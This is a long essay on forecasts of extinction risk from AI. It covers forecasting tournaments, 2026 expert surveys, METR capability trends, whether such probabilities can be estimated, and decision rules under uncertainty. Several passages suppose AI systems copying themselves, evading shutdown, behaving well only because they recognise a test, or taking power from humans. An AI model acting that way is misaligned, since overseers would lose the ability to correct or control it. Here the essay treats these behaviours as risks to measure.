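The tournament changed few minds, so in April and May 2023 the same institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, published in 2024. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. It found the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. Both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median worried participant spent 31.

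The sceptics and the worried group forecast "existential catastrophe", which covered extinction and also a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

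Neither misunderstanding nor disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist this century seems to explain the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

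The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median probability of a very bad outcome, including extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%.

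Many of the sceptics also thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Some of them would probably have refused to put present harms first.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The survey of May and June 2026 was the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI.

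| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who gave the 2100 figures and thought the rapid and slow futures equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall risk of a catastrophe at 6%. These experts' risk estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one.

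A survey from February 2026 produced much higher numbers for a different outcome. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

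People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite them. A critic of the survey complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought and that attendees had received essays promoting some of its conclusions, though many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The figure is good evidence of what people who work on extinction risk believe, but not of what AI researchers in general believe.

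The 25% is also not an estimate of extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. Another would not have counted a loss of direct control as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Comparing the 25% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would exaggerate the disagreement, because some respondents behind the higher number expect most humans to survive.

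### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could check which group had done better. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four measures of AI progress: three sets of test questions and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

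The rest of the results give little reason to trust the experts' 3% for extinction more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more over-optimistic about green technology than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

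Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The check does count against any low estimate that depends on AI improving slowly. But it doesn't show whether people who doubted that AI would be dangerous were right, since none of the four measures concerned how a powerful AI system would behave.

### What the progress of 2026 changes

Someone may think extinction is unlikely because they expect powerful AI to be far off or people to be able to control it. Events in 2026 have considerably weakened the first reason.

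METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

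Forecasters were still underestimating this trend in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate.

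In November METR also estimated how fast AI was improving at Anthropic, where AI systems now do part of the research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing.

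That estimate led the AI Futures Project to expect powerful AI sooner. The group is known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

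The dates are less certain than the direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that most influenced the AI Futures Project. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

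Long tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Models are also weaker at judgement. According to Newsroom America, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

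These criticisms mostly concern how capable AI is today, and they weaken the evidence for the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If progress continues at roughly this rate, starting from a level several times lower would delay reaching a given capability by months. Even a level 41 times lower would add about five and a half doublings, or a little under two years.

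In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. That number is very hard to defend at the end of 2026, and so is any estimate of extinction risk that depends on it.

The forecasters' answers suggest how much estimates of the risk should change with AI progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. For AI experts it was 6%, compared with 2%. The comparison is rough because the later question did not specify AI as the cause. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's forecast of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under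 slow progress.

All three increases are between threefold and fivefold. A funder who had relied on the superforecasters' figure should probably now use something nearer to 1%. That makes a big difference to a break-even calculation, though most people would still call the figure low. The increases might be larger if the organisers repeated the questions now, because people who once imagined powerful AI arriving in 2070 may think differently about it arriving in 2027, which would leave much less time to prepare.

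### Whether powerful AI would be controllable

Fast progress does not show that people will lose control of AI. A more capable system could be more dangerous, but it could also be better at understanding what people want. Thorstad argues that as systems learn from a wider range of situations, they become less likely to pick up a badly mistaken goal. Lifland and colleagues disagree, and write that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace the companies' own researchers. METR's measurements of speed do not support that claim, which is separate from the group's forecast of when such an AI will arrive.

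The February survey suggests that people's views on when artificial general intelligence will arrive are only loosely connected to their views on how likely extinction or disempowerment is. Every respondent gave at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045, and the median date for even odds was 2033. Their estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%, and those who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give only slightly higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

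Speed affects LeCun's version of the argument. If AI improves twice as fast, engineers have half as long to study one system's faults before the next arrives. AI might also speed up the search for those faults. Whether safety work would keep up depends partly on how easily researchers can check that work. The METR results are some cause for concern, because models did worst at tasks that call for judgement.

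The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had already said that progress in many AI abilities would not change their minds much, but that they would take more notice of real demonstrations that AI systems seek power or help to create lethal technologies. One of the best tests both sides could agree on was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

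## Can the probability of extinction from AI be estimated?

After the sceptics and worried experts had argued for eight weeks in 2023, their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. People who put present harms first on the ground that the probability of extinction is unknown would expect this, because they think neither group had a sound way to estimate it.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Gold (2026) renewed the complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replying that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one, yet most people would take the 10% for an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026) made much the same objection in *Stop trusting the extinction math*,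 but restated the forecast as a chance of destruction "by 2030", a far stronger claim than Hubinger's. This restatement shows how easily a forecast's terms change as people repeat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability. But they argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can give a sceptic good reasons for any particular probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster could appeal to past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail.

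They do not seem to have changed their minds since. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. They did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10%, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They published an essay arguing that giving AI systems the right goals is not enough to make AI safe, and that society also needs monitoring, defensive uses of AI and plans for recovering from attacks.

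### Past cases

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but the choice matters little for car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

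Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than that. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. The 2023 exercise supports their view. The sceptics appealed to slow historical change and the worried experts to the fate of less intelligent species. Each group had in effect picked a reference class, and neither could show that its own was the right one.

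Even plenty of data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern until one attack kills everybody gives a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more, so a very slight bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and those deaths would be evidence about present systems, which are not the ones people fear.

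### Theories, and why asteroids are different

Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have data on thousands of small ones. They can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, and extend that relationship to very large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones is more trustworthy than doing the same for terrorism, because impacts of all sizes come from the same physical process, while terrorists change their tactics.

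No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would have to match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much less reliable than the ones about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not establish whether people could control the system.

Asteroid estimates also become less certain when they have to account for human action. As titotal notes, astronomers can say how likely a huge asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but not how likely humanity is to deflect it. They can at least separate the two questions, but one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that nobody can do this for AI, because AI exists only through human activity and companies make it more controllable as a normal part of improving their products. Estimating the probability of extinction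 from AI therefore partly involves predicting what people will do about the danger.

A theory can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

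Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but the calculation has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of the disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point and conclude that any forecast that allows for such mistakes must be a guess, because no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong. This objection applies equally to anyone who claims to have shown that the risk from AI is one in a billion.

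### Judgement

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. Participants suggested that an AI might persuade people to hand over critical systems, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

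The estimates varied widely. Among AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. For extinction within a few years, titotal reports that AI experts' answers ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

Breaking the question into steps may not narrow the range of estimates. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Silver's most likely mistake, according to titotal, was overlooking that a candidate who survived the early stages would probably do well in the later ones. Differences in the probability given to each step also multiply. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, but six at 80% give 26% and six at 20%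 give 0.006%. Arguments with many steps, such as Carlsmith's, have the same problem.

Even though estimates differ widely, a few of the people making them might be very good at estimating the probability. The usual way to find out is to check how accurate their past predictions were.

### Checking a forecaster's record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is almost useless for judging their forecasts of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

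Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score. With the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, it would take around a hundred million. With the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), it would take around a trillion. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

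The numbers are this large because, in their example, F and G forecast different sets of events. Most of the difference between the two scores is then luck, since one forecaster may happen to get more surprising outcomes than the other. Tournaments can remove most of that luck by asking everyone the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but the calculation is short. With the log score it goes as follows:

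1. When the true probability is 1% or more, F and G give the same forecast and get the same score. Only the remaining questions, one in every hundred, can separate them.
2. On those questions, F usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. If F says 0.1% and G says 1%, F gains 0.009 points when the event doesn't happen and loses 2.3 when it does.
3. Averaged over all true probabilities between 0 and 1%, F gains about 0.0025 points a question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.
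4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total. That takes (1.645 × 0.0503 ÷ 0.00252)² questions, or about 1,100.
5. Because only one question in a hundred is of this kind, an unselected set would need about 110,000.

| What F and G forecast | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
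| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The first row gives only orders of magnitude. Including the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out would raise its figures to about 2 billion and 2 trillion. The other rows assume that the total score follows a bell curve. F's rare large losses make the real distribution lopsided, and accounting for this would add about a quarter to each number. The last row also assumes that organisers can recognise questions with a true probability below 1%. In practice, they could look for questions on which one forecaster says 1% and another says much less.

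A research institute could ask a forecaster a thousand questions, though that is a lot, and it would need fewer to catch someone who grossly exaggerates risks. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that person was either exaggerating or lucky, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Confirming a very low forecast is much harder. Ruling out a true rate of one in 100,000 in the same way would take about 300,000 questions, so nobody is likely to build a track record that supports a forecast of one in a million.

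Researchers have started on easier versions of this test. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, suggested asking people how likely someone is to die from lightning or a falling fridge. Researchers know roughly the right answers, so they can learn which ways of asking produce better forecasts. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking did improve forecasts.

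### Why extinction still escapes the test

Deaths from lightning happen at a steady rate that anyone can look up, but extinction can never count towards a forecaster's record, because nobody would survive to score the forecast. A test of forecasters would have to use other unlikely events, and skill at predicting those might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start preparing for aliens, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing.

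The problem of the reference class arises again in choosing questions for a fair test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. That is far fewer than a thousand questions, and few of them closely resembled the loss of control over an AI system. Even if a test exposed G's habit of never going below 1%, it would show only that G exaggerates in general, and 1% might still be right for AI.

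For its long-run questions, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it assumes people get closer to the truth by working harder, which may not happen when there is little evidence to find. Future participants could also all repeat a published median, such as 0.38%, and win prizes for agreeing.

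Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no forecaster's track record can show that a forecast of extinction is reliable, but they exaggerate how hard it is to test how well people forecast unlikely events in general.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 2022 tournament also included a survey of 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (one in 2), dying from lightning (one in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (one in 10 million). They then asked participants to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

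The figure for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong by a factor of more than 700, whatever the true probability is.

It is less clear which answer was worse. Percentages may push people towards numbers above 1%, because people seldom use percentages for anything rarer. The examples may have pushed them towards lower numbers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated.

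As of that 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who are probably less easily swayed. But the framing of a question can sway experts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The framing affected the answers to every prediction question, and past research gave no clear guidance on which framing was more accurate.

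Modesty can distort estimates too. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about one in 14,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction from AI are too high for other reasons. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. They also blame the log score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives a probability of zero and turns out to be wrong. They argue that a forecaster with a range of estimates in mind will therefore report the higher end.

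That last argument is weaker than the others. The log score rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of the range. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, their best answer is about 1%. An expected-value calculation needs the same number, because the 2% possibility accounts for almost all the expected deaths.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

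Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still have to rely on some view of how likely a disaster is, and that putting this view only in words makes it unclear. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%.

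Probability estimates can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the probability of extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same numbers in wildly different ways. But people learned how much risk Khan saw only because she gave a number.

The number can also be useful as an assumption. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he does not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation is correct even if nobody can tell whether a reduction of that size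 is realistic.

Another reply is that forecasters often do well on events that look unique. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. But forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border, and they knew of earlier invasions. They have much less evidence to use in estimating the probability of extinction from AI.

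The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. Alexander goes further in a post that titotal discusses, arguing that even made-up statistics can improve a decision. Someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population still knows that it is between ten and a trillion, and a guess uses that knowledge. In reply, titotal argues that populations have natural limits. Tanzania can't have more people than the world, and most people would have heard if it were as small as the Vatican. A guess at the probability of extinction has no such limits, so it could be wrong by a factor of a million.

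### Forecasting parts of the question

Forecasters can make scorable predictions about some of the events that would have to happen before AI could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is possible for progress in AI and its effects on the economy. According to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, existing forecasting tournaments are suited to tracking short-run events that might lead to a disaster, but settling long-run debates will need new methods. The Forecasting Research Institute developed one such method, "conditional trees", between May 2022 and October 2023. Researchers interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, to find questions about the next few years whose answers would be most informative about the long-run danger from AI.

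Forecasting questions that are easy to score may leave out what matters. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought good exam results could not even show whether AI would replace workers.

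The forecasts that are easiest to score, such as when powerful AI will arrive, explain little of the disagreement about extinction. In the 2023 exercise, both the sceptics and the worried group gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If almost all the danger comes from such systems, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its arrival estimate gives the probability that powerful AI, once built, leads to an existential catastrophe. That probability is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, so accurate forecasts of arrival would not close the gap.

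Failures of control are more informative. The sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if this happened. Such a finding would show that they had been seriously mistaken about AI, and other people could take that into account. The opposite result would be harder to interpret. The worried group could say that the systems were not yet capable enough, or that they had behaved well because they recognised the test.

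### Imprecision or total ignorance

If people knew nothing about the risk, they would have no reason to favor an estimate of 1% over one of 99% or one in a trillion. They also couldn't compare one risk with another. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which requires some idea of what raises the risk. One of their readers objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor shouldn't be confident in this claim either.

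People often know that something is very unlikely without being able to give a figure. One example, from titotal, is the chance that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year. The example counters the claim that we know nothing about a probability if we can't put a number on it, but it makes low estimates look easier to defend than they are. Even without statistics on banana peels, the death rate from falls among men in their seventies gives an upper limit for Putin's case, while no similar statistic gives one for the risk from AI.

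Very low estimates require a lot of confidence. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines a game in which a player makes statements with one-in-a-million certainty, winning a dollar for each correct one and losing a million dollars for each wrong one. He would happily play it with statements like "the sun will rise in the east tomorrow", but doubts that anyone should play it with predictions about AI over the next century. People can be confident that a lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, perhaps one in ten million, because they know how a lottery works. They disagree about the mechanism for AI. This weakens the objection that extinction is a very specific outcome and that such outcomes are often extremely improbable.

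Very high estimates are hard to defend for a similar reason. An estimate of 90% requires confidence in several disputed claims at once, including that AI systems will seek power, that countermeasures will fail and that nearly everyone will die as a result. Ed's mistake shows that ignorance alone does not justify even a 5% estimate.

The evidence therefore suggests that the probability is very imprecise but not completely unknown. Estimates of 0.1% and 10% are both defensible, and nobody has a method to show which is closer. People can still judge whether new evidence should raise or lower their estimate. For example, if an AI system evaded attempts to switch it off, that would be a reason for more worry whether someone had started at 0.1% or at 10%.

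## If the probability is unknown, does the risk deserve no weight?

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction from AI. The epistemic argument still depends on its third premise, that policy should give no weight to a risk of unknown probability. People often have to act without reliable probabilities, and economists and philosophers have devised several rules for doing so. Most of these rules do not treat an unknown probability as zero.

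### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A casino owner faces risk, because he knows the odds on his roulette wheel. People face uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty, when they can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds ignorance, in which people don't know all the possible outcomes.

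*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI involves something like ignorance, because nobody has yet imagined some of the harms it could cause. The funder has a narrower problem, which is that they don't know the probability of extinction. Nobody can list every way AI might kill everyone, but the funder already counts extinction among the possible outcomes and knows roughly how many people would die.

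A funder who can't settle on one probability can use a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Naming a single figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has, which the philosopher Mark Kaplan called "false precision". But the end points of a range can be just as hard to justify as a single figure.

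Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that using the full range from 0 to 1 whenever there is no evidence can make learning impossible. The range includes probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that new evidence barely moves them, so it stays as wide as before. Someone who used this range for the probability of extinction from AI might learn nothing about the risk even if an AI system evaded attempts to switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to new evidence, so they have reason to use a narrower range.

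### Choosing with a range

Suppose programme B removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, and the funder can say only that p is between 0 and 5%. B then prevents between 0 and 4,100 deaths in expectation, while A prevents 1,000. B is better only if p is above 1.2%.

One rule for such cases is minimax regret, which means picking the option with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a choice is the difference between what it achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If the funder chooses A and p is 5%, the regret is 3,100 deaths. If the funder chooses B and p is 0, the regret is 1,000. Under this rule, the funder should choose B.

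With only two options and a range like this one, minimax regret always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. A funder who refuses to estimate p but follows this rule will therefore make the same choice as one who estimates p at 2.5%. If the funder could split the budget, and the good done were proportional to the money spent, a funder following the rule would put about 76% into B and 24% into A, with a maximum regret of about 760 deaths.

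Another rule, maximin, is to pick the option with the best worst case. The answer depends on what the funder compares:

- **Total deaths.** The worst case for either programme is that p is 5%, which means 410 million expected deaths from extinction. There would be 3,100 fewer deaths in total with B than with A, so the funder chooses B.
- **Deaths prevented.** The worst case for B is that it prevents none, because p is 0. A always prevents 1,000, so the funder chooses A.

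A funder who compares deaths prevented guards against wasting the grant. But B prevents the fewest deaths if AI poses no danger of extinction, which would be very good news. People who want to prepare for the worst usually have a bad future in mind, so comparing total deaths seems closer to the rule's purpose.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) defends a more permissive rule called maximality. It rules out an option only if another option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Since A is better at some values of p and B at others, the funder may choose either.

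| Rule | p is between 0 and 5% | p is between 0 and 1% | B starts to win when the top of the range exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | B | A | 2.4% |
| Maximin, total deaths | B | A | 1.2% |
| Maximin, deaths prevented | A | A | Never, if the range starts at 0 |
| Maximality | Either | A | Never, but above 1.2% the funder may choose either |

All of these rules have problems. Maximin makes the funder act as if the most pessimistic probability were correct, and Mogensen comments that "rationality surely does not require such extreme pessimism". Maximality can let people turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5, but if your range of probabilities for the event is wide enough, maximality allows you to refuse each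 of them.

The rules all give the same answer, A, when the range is 0 to 1%, because A is then better at every probability in the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option that is worse whatever the facts turn out to be. The hard choices are between options that are each better in some circumstances.

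### Why "no weight" requires an upper limit

Giving the risk no weight has the same effect on the funder's decision as setting p at exactly 0. It is odd to adopt such a precise estimate on the ground that nobody can estimate the probability. A defender of the epistemic argument could say that A wins even though p is unknown, but under most of the rules that requires p to be below some limit, and "p is at most 1%", for example, is itself a claim about the probability.

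Total ignorance about p weakens the case for A further. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, B could prevent up to 82,000 deaths in expectation. The maximum regret from choosing A would be 81,000 deaths, compared with 1,000 from choosing B.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* sets no upper limit on the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk, but they add that "we just can't know for sure".

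They also note that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, although nobody has a good estimate of its probability either. But governments have reasons to ignore it that don't depend on the lack of an estimate. There is no record of an alien invasion in thousands of years of history, which is some evidence that one is very unlikely, and people have little idea what they could usefully do about it.

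Doubts about f may help the defender more than doubts about p. If B removed only a millionth of the risk, the defender would only need p to be below 12%, and many people who worry about AI would accept that it is.

### Precaution

Environmental lawyers and philosophers often argue that uncertainty is a reason for caution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle contradicts the epistemic argument's third premise.

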